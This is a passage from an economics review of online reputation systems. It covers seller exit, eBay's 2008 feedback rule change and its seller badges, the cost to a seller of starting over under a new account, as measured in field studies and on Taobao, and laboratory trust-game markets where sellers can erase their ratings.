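The consistency is impressive, but a full point is a very large difference in average rating. In *The Economic Functioning of Online Drugs Markets*, Bhaskar, Linacre and Machin (2017) examined more than 1.5 million sales and found that only a small proportion drew bad ratings, so most averages are close to the maximum. For a more realistic difference of 0.1 points, the estimates imply a hazard about 4 percent lower on Alphabay and about 10 percent lower on Nemesis.

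The average also includes ratings from a vendor's last weeks. Suppose a vendor with 100 five-star ratings takes payment from 20 more buyers, sends nothing, and gets one star from each. The average drops from 5 to 4.33 because the vendor was leaving. In the regression, this vendor looks the same as one who left because of a poor rating, so the larger sample does not settle whether the bad ratings or the decision to leave came first on eBay. Cuevas and Christin also found that ratings failed to predict which vendors would disappear in the next one to three months. Late damage to ratings could explain this, but disappearances are also hard to predict because few vendors disappear in any given month.

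Janetos and Tilly (2017), in *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs*, looked more closely at Agora, using 572,266 reviews of 1,482 vendors. Low-rated vendors made fewer sales and were more likely to exit. Cuevas and Christin also used data from Agora, so the two studies do not fully independently confirm each other.

Janetos and Tilly also estimated why bad sellers might leave first. They estimate that when a new seller's rating slips from 5.0 to 4.99, a high-quality seller loses about 2 percent of expected future profits, while a low-quality one loses about 11 percent. Their model assumes that sellers decide only whether to leave, and that nobody returns under another name.

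They point out that survivor bias also affects estimates of a good reputation's value. If bad vendors leave once their ratings fall, the low-rated vendors who remain are better than their ratings suggest, so comparing the prices of vendors who are still trading will understate that value.

Neither study could detect sellers who returned under new accounts. Janetos and Tilly note that they could not distinguish exit from inactivity. Cuevas and Christin looked for vendors who used the same name on more than one market, and on five markets those vendors had a hazard 32 to 41 percent lower than others. But matching names finds only vendors who want buyers to recognize them. A vendor who dropped a bad name and came back would appear in the data as one exit and one unrelated newcomer. A new account on Agora cost about $500, far more than on eBay, which presumably discouraged some vendors from starting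 over, though one with a damaged record and a profitable trade might still have paid it.

In all these histories, sellers' own behavior affects both their ratings and whether they leave. Sellers don't control changes to the platform's rules, so such a change gives a cleaner test of whether bad feedback drives them away. Klein and colleagues found that after eBay changed its rules in 2008, buyers became more satisfied but the rate at which sellers left did not change.

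## What happened to exit when eBay changed its rules

In May 2008 eBay stopped sellers from retaliating with bad ratings against buyers who complained. Buyers became happier with the service they got, but economists disagree about why. Klein and colleagues attribute the change to sellers improving. A second team attributes about half to three quarters of it to bad sellers leaving or losing market share.

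Because no seller chose the date of the change, a rise in exits afterwards would be good evidence that feedback drives bad sellers out. But the rule applied to every seller at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with, and anything else that happened in 2008 could distort the result.

### The end of retaliation

When eBay announced the change in January 2008, it said that sellers left retaliatory feedback eight times as often as buyers did. *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study* (Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, 2018) measured sellers' retaliation using eBay's internal data on electronics sales. When an unhappy buyer rated first, the seller responded with a negative or neutral rating 37 percent of the time, compared with 0.04 percent after a positive rating.

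Buyers had reason to care about their ratings because many also sold on eBay, and its listing pages did not separate ratings earned as a buyer from those earned as a seller. Some unhappy buyers therefore kept quiet, and bad service often did not show up in the seller's record. After the change, a careless seller had to take more care, accept a worse record, or abandon the account.

### Better service from the same sellers

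Klein and colleagues needed a measure of service that the new rule did not directly affect, so they used the detailed ratings. These ratings were already anonymous, so buyers had no new reason to grade differently after May 2008.

Across 5,224 sellers, the average detailed rating rose from 4.706 to 4.764. Ratings were so close together that this rise is roughly the gap between the 40th and 60th percentiles. Sellers who had been below the median improved by 0.090 stars, and those above it by 0.032. Low scorers often improve by chance, but when Klein and colleagues grouped sellers by their August 2007 scores instead, the weaker group still improved only after the rule change.

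The rate at which sellers left eBay hardly changed. Just before the new rule, about 1.2 percent of sellers became inactive each month, and the rule's estimated effect was an increase of 0.04 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. By May 2009, 33 percent of sellers rated below the median had left, compared with 18 percent of those above it, but the new rule did not noticeably widen this gap.

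Klein and colleagues concluded that the new rule reduced moral hazard but not adverse selection. They argue that most sellers lost less by improving their service than they would have by giving up their eBay business. Of the 470 negative comments they read from before the change, 43 percent were complaints about communication, which is easy to fix. However, 38 percent were complaints that nothing had arrived, and some of the sellers involved may never have meant to send anything.

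The estimated change in exit is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of about a quarter in the monthly exit rate to a rise of about a third. Some sellers may also have left before the change took effect, because eBay announced it four months ahead. Exit did rise between January and May 2008, and it rose faster among poorly rated sellers. But that rise could also come from the way Klein and colleagues chose their sample, which includes only sellers who stayed long enough to collect at least ten detailed ratings.

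### Bad sellers lost market share

Hui and colleagues studied all electronics sales on eBay from July 2007 to July 2009. After the rule change, negative ratings fell by half, low detailed ratings by 19 percent and disputes by 17 percent. They then asked how much of the improvement came from sellers doing better and how much from customers moving to better sellers.

The paper explains the calculation with two invented sellers. The worse one disappoints 10 percent of its buyers and makes 40 percent of all sales. The better one disappoints 5 percent and makes the other 60 percent. After the rule change, the worse seller still disappoints 10 percent but makes only 20 percent of sales, and the better one disappoints 1 percent. The overall share of disappointed buyers falls from 7 percent to 2.8 percent.

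If only the market shares had changed, the overall figure would have fallen by 1 point, to 6 percent, so customers switching sellers would account for 24 percent of the 4.2-point improvement. If only the service had changed, the figure would have fallen to 4.6 percent, leaving 1.8 points, or 43 percent, for switching. Hui and colleagues report both estimates because the result depends on which change comes first in the calculation.

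For eBay, they attribute 49 to 77 percent of the improvement to shifts in market share, which they call a reduction in adverse selection. When they used other time windows and allowed for earlier trends, their estimates ranged from 42 to 97 percent. This percentage can be large even if no sellers leave, as in their example. A bad seller's market share can fall even if its sales don't, because its competitors may grow.

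There is direct evidence that the worst sellers' sales shrank. Each act of retaliation was associated with about 18 fewer sales over the following six months before the change, and more than 70 fewer after it. The average seller sold 30 items in six months, so larger sellers must account for most of this drop.

The evidence that more sellers left is much weaker. Hui and colleagues define exit as either three or six months without a sale. The estimated rise in exit is 16.5 percentage points under one definition and 1.6 under the other, but the paper's table and text differ on which is which. The larger estimate also depends on the assumption that exit was otherwise falling by 4.3 points a month, which no exit rate can do for long.

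### Why the two studies disagree

| | Klein and colleagues | Hui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers studied | A sample from five product categories, drawn in May 2007 | All electronics sellers, July 2007 to July 2009 |
| Definition of exit | No further ratings before the data end | No sales for three or six months |
| Change in exit | +0.04 percentage points a month, not significant | +1.6 or +16.5 percentage points |
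| Bad sellers losing market share | Not counted as less adverse selection | Counted as less adverse selection |

Hui and colleagues attribute the different findings on exit to Klein and colleagues' sample. Klein and colleagues chose their sellers a year before the rule change, so those still trading in May 2008 were fairly experienced and unlikely to leave. This criticism is fair, because sellers who opened accounts in early 2008 had the least to lose by dropping them and were not in the sample.

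But the sample cannot be the main reason the two studies disagree. When Hui and colleagues applied their own calculation to Klein and colleagues' data, they still attributed 48 to 58 percent of the improvement to reduced adverse selection. The results for the same sellers therefore differ greatly depending on whether the calculation counts a loss of market share.

Hui and colleagues have a good reason to count selling less as a form of exit. Many people who give up selling professionally on eBay still occasionally sell a used phone, and under a strict definition of exit they would be counted as if nothing had changed. But someone who now sells three phones a year has not left. The difference hardly matters to buyers, who meet fewer bad sellers either way. It matters a great deal for identity resets, because a seller who keeps the old account and sells less on it has not tried to escape its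 record.

Klein and colleagues also looked for a drop in activity and found no sudden change in the number of detailed ratings sellers received. But they used a 12-month average, which would make a sudden drop look like a slow decline. After the change, the average for poorly rated sellers began to fall by about 0.6 ratings a month from a base of 39. Growth among well-rated sellers stalled at about the same time, so a weaker economy may explain both.

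The two sides now nearly agree about exit. *Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019), a paper by two of the same researchers and two new co-authors, summarizes the earlier result as showing that low-quality sellers "do not exit" but shrink dramatically. That summary fits the evidence better than the 2018 paper's statement that the very worst sellers left at a high rate.

### A stricter badge brought in new sellers

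In September 2009 eBay replaced its Powerseller badge with a stricter one called Top Rated Seller. To earn it, a seller needed at least $3,000 in sales over the past year and very few low ratings or disputes, on top of the old requirements. The share of sellers with a badge fell from around 10 percent to about 4 percent.

The new rules could affect newcomers, who always start without a badge. Buyers had good reason to distrust a seller without one under the old rules, but now many decent sellers lacked one too, so not having a badge looked less suspicious. That should help honest beginners, but also sellers starting over to escape a bad record.

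*Certification, Reputation and Entry* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019), an earlier draft of *Raising the Bar*, tested how the stricter badge affected entry by comparing about 400 product categories. The share of badged sellers who stood to lose their badge was under 10 percent in some categories and about half in others. The less affected categories serve as a comparison group, which the studies of the 2008 change lacked.

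More sellers entered the categories where more badges disappeared. Where the share of badged sellers who stood to lose the badge was ten percentage points higher, about 1.2 more sellers entered each month for every 100 already there. Around 34 per 100 had entered in the month before the change, so this is an increase of 3 or 4 percent. The increase faded after six months.

The study counts sellers as entrants when they first list something in a category, and 87 percent of these entrants already sold elsewhere on eBay. The other 13 percent had new accounts, and for them the increase was about 0.3 sellers per 100, from a base of 4.5.

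The entrants were also better on average. They scored about 0.6 percentage points higher on Nosko and Tadelis's measure, the share of all transactions that drew positive feedback, for each ten-point difference in lost badges. The main results exclude entrants who made no sale in their second year, so they would leave out a seller who cheated a dozen buyers and left before then. Hui and colleagues report similar results without this restriction.

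In *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023), a research summary from the American Economic Association, Hui says that a stricter badge attracts more very good sellers and more very bad ones. The 2019 results support the first claim better than the second. Entrants in the top two deciles became significantly better, while the change in the bottom decile was too small to distinguish from chance.

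Among sellers who left, the pattern was roughly reversed, with a smaller share coming from the very top and bottom of the quality range. This would make sense if the stricter badge had made staying more attractive to both groups. But the study doesn't show whether the change led more or fewer sellers to leave, because it compares only the quality of those who left.

Existing sellers who lost their badge and won it back within three months responded by raising their quality. Those who did not win it back showed no clear improvement over the first six months.

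### The 2016 badge left out most buyer ratings

eBay changed the badge again in February 2016. According to Sifat and Alam, in *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do*, a summary that the American Marketing Association published in April 2026, eBay thought the old criteria unfair because a courier strike could cost a careful seller the badge. Under the new rules, eBay looked at late shipping, cancelled orders and claims that it had decided against the seller. Negative ratings no longer counted towards the badge, though buyers could still see them.

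In *Designing Quality Certificates*, the working paper behind that summary, Hui, Jin and Liu (2022) found that sellers improved on the things eBay now measured. Sellers just short of the new threshold improved much more than those just above it. Sales also became more concentrated among large sellers, especially in categories with critical buyers.

The redesign probably gave badly rated sellers less reason to start over. They could now keep the badge by shipping on time and settling claims, whereas a new account needed 100 sales and $1,000 in revenue within a year to earn it. But Hui and colleagues cannot test this because, to avoid complications from entry and exit, they kept only sellers who had listed something before eBay's announcement, between the announcement and the change, and after the change. All 380,978 sellers in the sample had therefore stayed through the change.

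### Nobody checked whether sellers came back

None of these studies tested whether sellers who left had returned under new accounts. Klein and colleagues followed a fixed list of accounts, which left out new ones. The data on electronics sales would have included a returning seller's new account, but the analysis would not have linked it to the old one. In the study of the 2009 badge, a returning seller would be counted among the 13 percent of entrants treated as new to eBay.

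Such returns could distort the count of exits and also make a seller's improved behavior look like the departure of a bad seller. Suppose Mara, the invented lens seller, disappoints one buyer in ten. After the 2008 change she drops her account, opens another and disappoints only one in a hundred. She has started to behave better, which is a reduction in moral hazard, but in the data a bad account disappears and a good one arrives, which looks like a reduction in adverse selection. If she behaves as before under the new name, her old account still counts as a bad seller who left.

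Hui and colleagues found that sellers with fewer than 12 sales a year drew more complaints for the first few months after the 2008 change, then began to recover after about six months. The researchers suggest that bad small sellers left and good new ones replaced them. Some of those new sellers could have been the old ones under different names.

eBay could check this by counting how many of the accounts that went quiet after May 2008 share a bank account or postal address with a later one. The internal data that Hui and colleagues describe cover transactions, ratings and disputes, but not these details.

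Klein and colleagues' figures give a rough upper limit on how many sellers left and returned under new accounts because of the rule change. The limit is about four a month per 1,000 sellers, the most extra exits that their margin of error allows. It applies only to fairly established sellers, and it would miss those who left before May 2008 or kept using their old accounts to shop. Still, the new rule does not seem to have led large numbers of established sellers to open new accounts.

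## What a new account costs a seller

Established eBay sellers may have kept their accounts after the 2008 change because new ones would have earned them less. The best measurement of this newcomer penalty comes from a field experiment with vintage postcards. Buyers were willing to pay about 8 percent more to a dealer's established account than to the same dealer's new accounts. A penalty of that size might stop a seller from cheating one customer, but probably not from cheating many at once.

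### The postcard experiment

*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) describes the first randomized field experiment on an internet reputation system. Co-author John Swanson sold vintage postcards on eBay, where he had a score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He opened seven new seller accounts and sold similar goods through the old and new accounts for twelve weeks.

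Swanson matched 200 pairs of lots by subject and value, then randomly chose which lot in each pair to list under the old account. He listed the two lots in different weeks, gave each new account its own layout and email address, and provided the same service under every name. Starting prices ranged from $4.99 to $49.99.

A seller who returns under a new account is in much the same position as Swanson was when selling through new accounts, with the same skill and goods but no record. The effect of the record is harder to isolate in ordinary sales data, because sellers with long records also tend to write better listings and answer questions faster.

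Swanson accidentally gave two pairs mismatched starting prices, which left 198 pairs. The old account sold 63 percent of its lots and the new ones sold 56 percent. The old account did better in 81 pairs and the new ones in 58, and the rest were ties. After allowing for unsold lots, Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers would pay the old account 8.1 percent more, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot.

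The estimate is rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −1 to 19 percent. It is statistically significant by the usual standard only if one assumes in advance that buyers don't prefer unknown sellers. It also depends on how one treats lots with a single bidder, which sold at the starting price. Resnick and colleagues took those prices at face value, but when they treated them as upper limits on what the market would pay, the estimate rose to about 19.5 percent.

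Some of the difference may come from loyal customers. People who had left Swanson feedback before made up 24 percent of the bidders on the old account's lots and 11 percent on the new accounts' lots, counting each person once per lot. This makes it harder to say what the public record alone is worth. Separating the two matters less for resets, because a seller who changes names to hide the past can't tell regular customers where to find the new account.

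Studies of other goods give mixed results. Resnick and colleagues cite an estimate that golf club sellers with more than 675 positive ratings earned $45.76 more than sellers with none, or about 11 percent of the average price. But three of the 15 earlier studies they reviewed found no effect of positive ratings. *Reputational Returns in Online Illegal Drug Trade* (Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie, 2025) cites a later meta-analysis in which about 41 percent of studies found that a good reputation did not affect price or lowered it. The 8.1 percent figure is plausible for cheap collectibles, but the figure for laptops could be quite different.

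### A few ratings made no visible difference

By the end of the twelve weeks, the busiest new account had 17 positive ratings. These early ratings did not measurably narrow the gap with the old account. If anything, the new accounts did slightly worse in the last four weeks than in the first four, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Perhaps 17 ratings still look like very few next to the old account's 2,000.

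Resnick and colleagues then tested whether negative ratings hurt a new account. They bought lots from three of the new accounts and left one or two negative ratings on each, complaining that the cards were not as described. Swanson sold another 35 matched pairs, with one lot in each pair from a blemished new account and the other from a clean one. The clean accounts sold 16 lots and the blemished ones 14. Among pairs where the outcomes differed, the blemished account did better 11 times and the clean one 9 times.

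Buyers had good reason to care about a negative rating early in a seller's record. In eBay transactions from February 1999, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no complaints received a neutral or negative rating on 0.7 percent of sales, compared with 2.5 percent for similar sellers with exactly one previous complaint.

Resnick and colleagues think most buyers never saw the negatives. eBay's listing page then showed only the net score, and buyers had to click through to find the complaints. An account with 12 positives and one negative had a score of 11. In 2003 eBay began displaying the percentage of positive ratings, which for the same account would be about 92 percent. Cabral and Hortaçsu's 2004 draft supports this explanation. It found that the percentage of negatives affected prices only after eBay started to display it.

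The test had other problems. The complaints were short and came from accounts with no feedback of their own, and one new account received both its negatives within a minute. With only 35 pairs, the researchers could also have missed a modest effect.

Taken at face value, the result means that a fresh account is worth little more than a new account with a bad rating. A beginner who gets a bad rating in the first month therefore gains almost nothing by starting over, but also has little reason to fear the rating. This fits the prediction that, where new accounts are free, they should do no better than the worst-rated account still trading.

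The test is much weaker evidence about sellers with long records. None of the blemished accounts had more than two negatives, and none had more than 14 positives at the start. The sellers Cabral and Hortaçsu studied were mostly well established, and their sales growth fell after a first negative. An established account may therefore lose a good deal from complaints and still be worth more than a new one.

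### Newcomers on Taobao

The postcard experiment measured prices over a few weeks. The best evidence on sales volume and survival comes from Taobao. In *Reputation Premium and Reputation Management*, Fan, Ju and Xiao (2016) followed a random quarter of Taobao's sellers from March 2010 to April 2011. They compared 329,169 new sellers with 104,138 established ones. New sellers averaged 40 transactions and $877 in revenue a month, while established sellers averaged 328 transactions and $5,966.

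Taobao adds up a seller's ratings and converts the total into a grade, which it displays as hearts, diamonds or crowns. Fan and colleagues estimated how a seller's monthly revenue changed when its grade went up. One more grade raised revenue by 38 percent for established sellers but lowered it by about 17 percent for new sellers.

The proposed explanation is that new sellers cut prices to reach the next grade sooner, and cut them more as they approach grades that buyers notice. One more grade led new sellers to make 5 percent more transactions, while revenue per transaction fell by 3 percent. These results fit the explanation, but the price cut is small.

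Selling 5 percent more at prices 3 percent lower should also leave revenue roughly unchanged, not down 17 percent. The discrepancy probably comes from months without sales, about 9 percent of the new sellers' months. The price estimate leaves these months out, but the revenue estimate counts each as 0.01 yuan, so a few more of them look like a very large percentage loss. The evidence that newcomers accept lower prices is therefore stronger than the evidence that they lose a sixth of their revenue.

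Of the 52,998 sellers who first appeared in April 2010, 34 percent were still selling six months later and 22 percent after a year. Among established sellers, 92 percent were still selling after six months and 79 percent after a year.

Fan and colleagues estimate that aggressive price cutting lowers a newcomer's chance of survival, but the standard error is more than twice as large as the estimate, so the result gives no real support to the claim. Newcomers also fail for many reasons unrelated to their records, such as poor products or a loss of interest. Someone who has already run a shop for years should do better than the average beginner, so the 22 percent figure overstates the risk for a returning seller.

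Fan and colleagues tracked 32,443 of the April newcomers and found that a higher grade raised revenue more once a seller's rating score had passed 250, the point at which Taobao awards a first diamond. At the average newcomer's pace of 40 transactions a month, a seller who starts over would take about six months to get through the weak period before that point.

### How quickly buyers learn about a seller

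Buyers can form a fairly accurate opinion of a seller much sooner than that. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, estimate that after 25 transactions, of which about 17 have drawn ratings, the record identifies the seller's type correctly more than 95 percent of the time. (The three had worked on opposite sides of the disagreement about eBay's 2008 rule change.)

Their model has two types of seller, high-quality and low-quality. Either type can give a buyer a good or a bad experience, but good experiences are more common with high-quality sellers. Let µ be the probability that buyers give to a seller's being high-quality. If a good experience has probability *h* with a high-quality seller and *l* with a low-quality one, a good experience changes µ to

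µ*h* / (µ*h* + (1 − µ)*l*).

Suppose µ starts at 70 percent, *h* is 90 percent and *l* is 50 percent (the last two numbers are invented). One good experience raises µ to 81 percent, while one bad experience lowers it to 32 percent. An early complaint should therefore make buyers much more wary, so the researchers were surprised that the postcard buyers were indifferent.

Buyers in the model are more likely to leave a rating when they have learned something new, and less willing to report bad experiences than good ones. Hui and colleagues checked this against eBay's internal data on sellers who listed their first item in March 2011. Buyers did rate early sales more often than later ones. After a buyer left a negative rating by mistake, later buyers became more likely to leave a rating, and their ratings were more often negative.

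The starting figure of 70 percent comes from a survey of American online shoppers that Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) describe in an earlier version of the paper. It puts the 95 percent in context because, if the shoppers are right, a buyer who assumed every new eBay seller was good would already be right 70 percent of the time.

The result suggests that a consistently careless seller can make about 25 sales on a new account before their carelessness shows in the record again. They could keep opening new accounts, but would face the newcomer penalty almost all the time. The model is less informative about a capable seller who decides to defraud a few customers, because it assumes that a seller's quality never changes. That seller could start again, serve 25 buyers well and earn a record that correctly shows they are capable.

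### What a reset costs: an illustration

These figures give a rough estimate of the newcomer penalty in the break-even condition. Suppose an item sells for $100 from a new account and $108.10 from an established one, and that the difference disappears after 25 sales. Starting over then costs 25 × $8.10, or about $200. Suppose also that a seller who takes a payment and ships nothing gains $100, because they still have the item. A seller who cheats one buyer and then opens a new account loses about $100 overall. Cheating two buyers roughly breaks even, and cheating three leaves the seller about $100 ahead.

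The assumption of 25 sales matters most and is the weakest. Hui and colleagues measured how quickly ratings reveal a seller's type, not how quickly prices recover. In the postcard experiment, prices had not measurably recovered after as many as 17 positive ratings, and on Taobao the benefits of a record grew after 250 ratings. The table shows how much the estimated cost changes with the size and length of the penalty.

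| Penalty on a $100 item | How long it lasts | Cost of starting over | Buyers a seller must cheat before a reset pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8.10 | 25 sales | $203 | 3 |
| $19.50 | 25 sales | $488 | 5 |
| $8.10, shrinking steadily to nothing | 250 sales | about $1,010 | 11 |
| $8.10 | 250 sales | $2,025 | 21 |

Even in the last row, a seller with a few dozen orders waiting could profit by shipping none of them. Starting over costs the same however many buyers the seller has cheated, but the gain grows with each one. The newcomer penalty therefore deters occasional dishonesty better than it deters a large final fraud. Mara, the invented lens seller, also profited by cheating in her mildest case, which is close to the first row.

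The answer also depends on several other assumptions. The 8.1 percent comes from lots worth about $15, and buyers may want a larger discount before they trust a stranger with $100. The calculation leaves out the identity cost and any delay from selling fewer items at first. It assumes the seller keeps the money, which is doubtful on Taobao, where an escrow service holds the payment until the buyer accepts the goods. It also assumes all the cheated buyers have paid before the first complaint appears. If complaints appear after two sales, the seller may never find a third victim at the full price.

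The comparison is with an excellent record because that is what a seller loses by cheating for the first time. A seller who already has a lot of negative feedback loses less, and may lose nothing by starting over.

### Cheaper ways to build a record

A returning seller may also be able to shorten the penalty. In an early draft of the postcard study, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2002) warned that internet sellers could build a reputation quickly "with the intent of cashing it out".

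Jennifer Brown and John Morgan found an eBay market that made this easy. *Some eBay Users Abuse Auction Site's Feedback System, Professor Finds* (2007), a news release from the University of California, Berkeley, reports that they counted 6,526 listings between June and December 2005 that seemed meant mainly to generate feedback. More than three-quarters sold. Most offered a nearly worthless item at a fixed price of one cent, and the seller lost 29 cents on each sale after eBay's fees. Buyer and seller could then rate each other, which raised both their scores.

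One seller posted 304 such offers in June 2005. After reaching a score of 598 at a net loss of $87.64, the seller began offering undeveloped land, with opening bids from $2,200 to $6,000. None of the land sales drew a positive rating. Brown and Morgan don't appear to have established that these buyers were cheated, but the case shows how little a seller had to spend to make an account with no history look experienced.

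At 29 cents each, 100 ratings would cost $29, far less than the $200 in the illustration. But they might not remove the penalty, since Swanson's first 17 ratings had no measurable effect on his prices. Matching his score of 2,000 would cost about $580 and require 2,000 different buyers, which would be worthwhile if the penalty lasts 250 sales but not if it lasts 25.

Sellers can also collect ratings by buying things. Brown and Morgan paid one cent for an e-book that advised readers to buy 100 items costing almost nothing to reach a score of 100 within days. eBay counts ratings from purchases and sales towards the same score, and collecting ratings as a buyer has become safer since the 2008 rule change. Taobao keeps buyer and seller scores separate, so purchases don't raise a seller's grade. It also counts no more than six positive ratings a month from the same buyer, which limits how much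 a seller's friends can help.

Building up a record through purchases isn't necessarily a sign of bad intentions. In Cabral and Hortaçsu's model, better sellers have more to gain from doing this because they expect to keep the account and benefit from it for longer.

Taobao has also let sellers openly pay buyers for leaving feedback on a product, through its reward-for-feedback system. Li, Tadelis and Zhou (2020), in *Buying reputation as a signal of quality*, argue that if the feedback is truthful, only sellers of good products will want to pay for it. The incentive should be strongest for products without feedback and sellers without an established name. They found that sellers did tend to offer rewards on high-quality products, especially ones without established feedback, and that the rewards increased sales by 36 percent.

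This partly solves Friedman and Resnick's problem that buyers can't treat honest newcomers better than returning cheats. A newcomer with good products can pay to be judged early, but a newcomer with bad products has no reason to, since the payment would only bring complaints. It doesn't keep out everyone with a bad past, because a seller who once took money for goods that never arrived may still have excellent goods to sell, and could use the rewards to recover faster.

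### Does a small penalty mean that feedback works?

A small newcomer penalty could be a sign that feedback is working, even if it looks like a weak deterrent. Jiao, Przepiorka and Buskens (2024, *Rationality and Society*) argue that dishonest sellers are exposed sooner when traders leave truthful feedback more often, so fewer of them enter the market. Most newcomers are then honest, and buyers have less reason to demand a discount from them. On this view, buyers paid Swanson's new accounts only about 8 percent less because eBay's feedback had already kept most bad sellers away.

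Jiao and colleagues tested part of this argument in two laboratory experiments that varied how often sellers' behavior became public. If the argument is right, sellers without a record should offer more discounts when feedback is rarer. They did not offer significantly more. The researchers think this is because buyers already trusted sellers without a record, so these sellers had little need to win them over. The result does not confirm the argument, but it is only weak evidence against it, because real buyers risk more than laboratory participants do.

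Perhaps most sellers would be honest even without feedback. *Trust, reputation, and the value of promises in online auctions* (2023) used eBay auctions and an internet experiment to study promises that buyers could not verify. Buyers trusted the promises whether or not the seller had a good reputation, and even when there was no reputation system, and sellers mostly did not exploit that trust. If that is typical, the penalty for having a new account is small because newcomers rarely cheat, and feedback explains less of sellers' honesty.

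The 1999 figures give some support to the idea that newcomers were fairly safe. Sellers with short, clean records drew complaints on only 0.7 percent of sales. Even if every buyer who complained had lost the whole price, a 0.7 percent discount would have covered the risk. Many unhappy buyers say nothing, and an account with no ratings is probably riskier than one with five, but the true risk would have to be far higher than the complaint rate to justify an 8 percent discount. The discount may have been closer to Friedman and Resnick's dues than to a fair price for the risk.

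Whichever explanation is right, a seller considering cheating faces the same prices. If buyers trust newcomers because most are honest, a dishonest seller who returns under a new name benefits from that trust too. Quick exposure will deter someone who expects to keep disappointing buyers, because the next account will soon look as bad as the last. It does little to deter a competent seller who plans one large fraud followed by years of good service, and who can start over more cheaply when most newcomers are honest.

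## Laboratory markets where sellers can erase their ratings

In Wibral's laboratory market, sellers who could erase their ratings for free treated buyers worse than sellers with permanent ratings did, and the least honest of them earned the most. Buyers grew warier of newcomers, as Friedman and Resnick predicted, but resets were still profitable.

### A market with genuine newcomers

Participants played the trust game, which reduces a sale to two decisions. The buyer and the seller each start a round with 10 tokens. The buyer can send the seller any whole number of tokens, and the experimenter triples that amount. The seller then decides how much to give back. If the buyer sends 8, the seller receives 24. Giving back 12 would leave the buyer with a 50 percent profit, but the seller would keep 12 more tokens by giving back nothing. Wibral measured buyers' trust by the amount they sent, and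 sellers' honesty by the buyer's percentage return.

Each session had 12 people and lasted 20 rounds. Participants kept the same role throughout and never met the same partner twice in a row. After each trade the buyer had to rate the seller positive, neutral or negative, and the next buyer saw the seller's latest rating and the totals.

Three buyers and three sellers began in round 1, and one more buyer and one more seller joined in each of rounds 4, 8 and 13. Before joining, the latecomers earned money by counting letters in a text. Everyone knew that newcomers would arrive, but not when or how many. A buyer who saw the label "new player" therefore couldn't tell whether the seller had just arrived or had just erased a bad record.

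Wibral ran eight sessions with permanent ratings, eight in which sellers could erase their ratings before any round, and eight without ratings.

| Average per round | Permanent ratings | Erasable ratings | No ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens buyers sent (out of 10) | 7.04 | 6.00 | 5.16 |
| Buyers' return on what they sent | 61% | 36% | 16% |
| Buyers' earnings | 14.49 | 12.33 | 11.07 |
| Sellers' earnings | 19.58 | 19.67 | 19.25 |

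Buyers bore the whole loss from erasable ratings, while sellers as a group earned about the same with or without them. Part of the loss came from trades that never happened, as buyers sent nothing in 15 percent of rounds when sellers could erase their ratings, compared with 8 percent when they could not.

Buyers sent less when sellers could erase their ratings, but this explains only about 5 points of the 25-point fall in returns. Wibral estimated that with permanent ratings, buyers sending these smaller amounts would still have earned 56 percent.

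The evidence for the effect is moderate. People in the same session influence each other, so the most cautious tests treat each session as a single observation. On those tests the p-value is 0.09 for the amount sent and 0.06 for the return, both above the usual 0.05 threshold. A regression that uses every round gives a p-value of 0.02 for the return. Results also varied a lot between sessions. With erasable ratings, buyers earned 81 percent in one session, as much as in the best session with permanent ratings, and lost 6 percent in another.

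The evidence that erasable ratings are better than none is weaker. The session-level p-values are 0.43 for the amount sent and 0.14 for the return, although regressions give p-values between 0.05 and 0.09 for the return. Trust collapsed in one of the sessions without ratings, where buyers sent an average of 1.24 tokens. Excluding that session would raise the no-ratings average to 5.72, just below the 6.00 with erasable ratings, but the gap in returns would remain.

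### When sellers erased their ratings

Sellers erased their ratings in 28.4 percent of the rounds in which they could. Of these resets, 63 percent came as soon as the seller's record turned bad, at a net rating of −1 (one more negative rating than positive ones). Of the sellers who reached −1, 86 percent reset.

They had good reason to. Buyers sent 3.29 tokens to a seller at −1 and 4.88 to a newcomer. (The 3.29 is a rough figure. So many sellers at −1 reset that, going by these percentages, buyers met one only about 20 times.)

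Another 25 percent of resets came at a net rating of zero, even though buyers sent sellers with that rating 4.89 tokens, the same amount they sent newcomers. Buyers also saw the latest rating separately, and a positive one raised the amount they sent by almost 1.3 tokens. A seller could therefore split the money fairly once, collect a larger sum from the next buyer, keep it, and erase both ratings.

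Some sellers' records fit this strategy. Buyers who dealt with identities that lasted several rounds made a profit early on and a loss in the final round. Cabral and Hortaçsu saw a similar burst of complaints before sellers left eBay, but couldn't tell whether those sellers had cheated or run into trouble. In Wibral's market, nothing can get lost in the mail, so sellers who gave back too little did so by choice. But some may have cheated on impulse and decided to reset only after seeing the bad rating.

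Sellers fell roughly into two groups. One group reset their ratings at most once and gave buyers fairly good returns, while the other reset them often and gave little back.

### A penalty too small to deter

Over the eight sessions, 24 sellers joined late, while existing sellers reset their ratings about 209 times, so about 90 percent of the "new players" that buyers met after the first round were existing sellers who had reset. Buyers earned a 40 percent return from genuine newcomers, −10 percent from sellers who had reset, and 52 percent from sellers who had a record.

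When sellers could erase their ratings, buyers lost money on newcomers overall and would have earned the most by sending them nothing. But they still sent newcomers 4.88 tokens, perhaps because it felt wrong to shut out someone who might be honest. When ratings were permanent, buyers sent newcomers 7.38 tokens, slightly more than they sent the average seller. The option to erase ratings therefore caused the distrust of newcomers in this market, which also hurt genuine newcomers.

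Newcomers did better than sellers at −1, which should not happen in theory. By a rough calculation, the penalty for being new was also too small to remove the gain from cheating and resetting. Buyers sent 6.79 tokens to a seller with a net rating of +1, who would end the round with about 20 tokens after returning the usual 52 percent. A seller who keeps everything and resets every round ends with 24.6. To bring that down to 20, buyers would have had to send newcomers about 3.4 tokens, half of what they sent a seller at +1. The actual discount was 28 percent, still much larger than the 8 percent that Resnick and colleagues measured on eBay.

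Few sellers went that far. A return of −10 percent means that sellers who had reset gave back about nine-tenths of what the buyer sent and kept the rest of the tripled amount. Cheating was still profitable when ratings could be erased. Sellers who collected more negative than positive ratings earned 20.74 tokens a round, compared with 18.39 for those with more positives. With permanent ratings, the two groups earned 19.75 and 19.22, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

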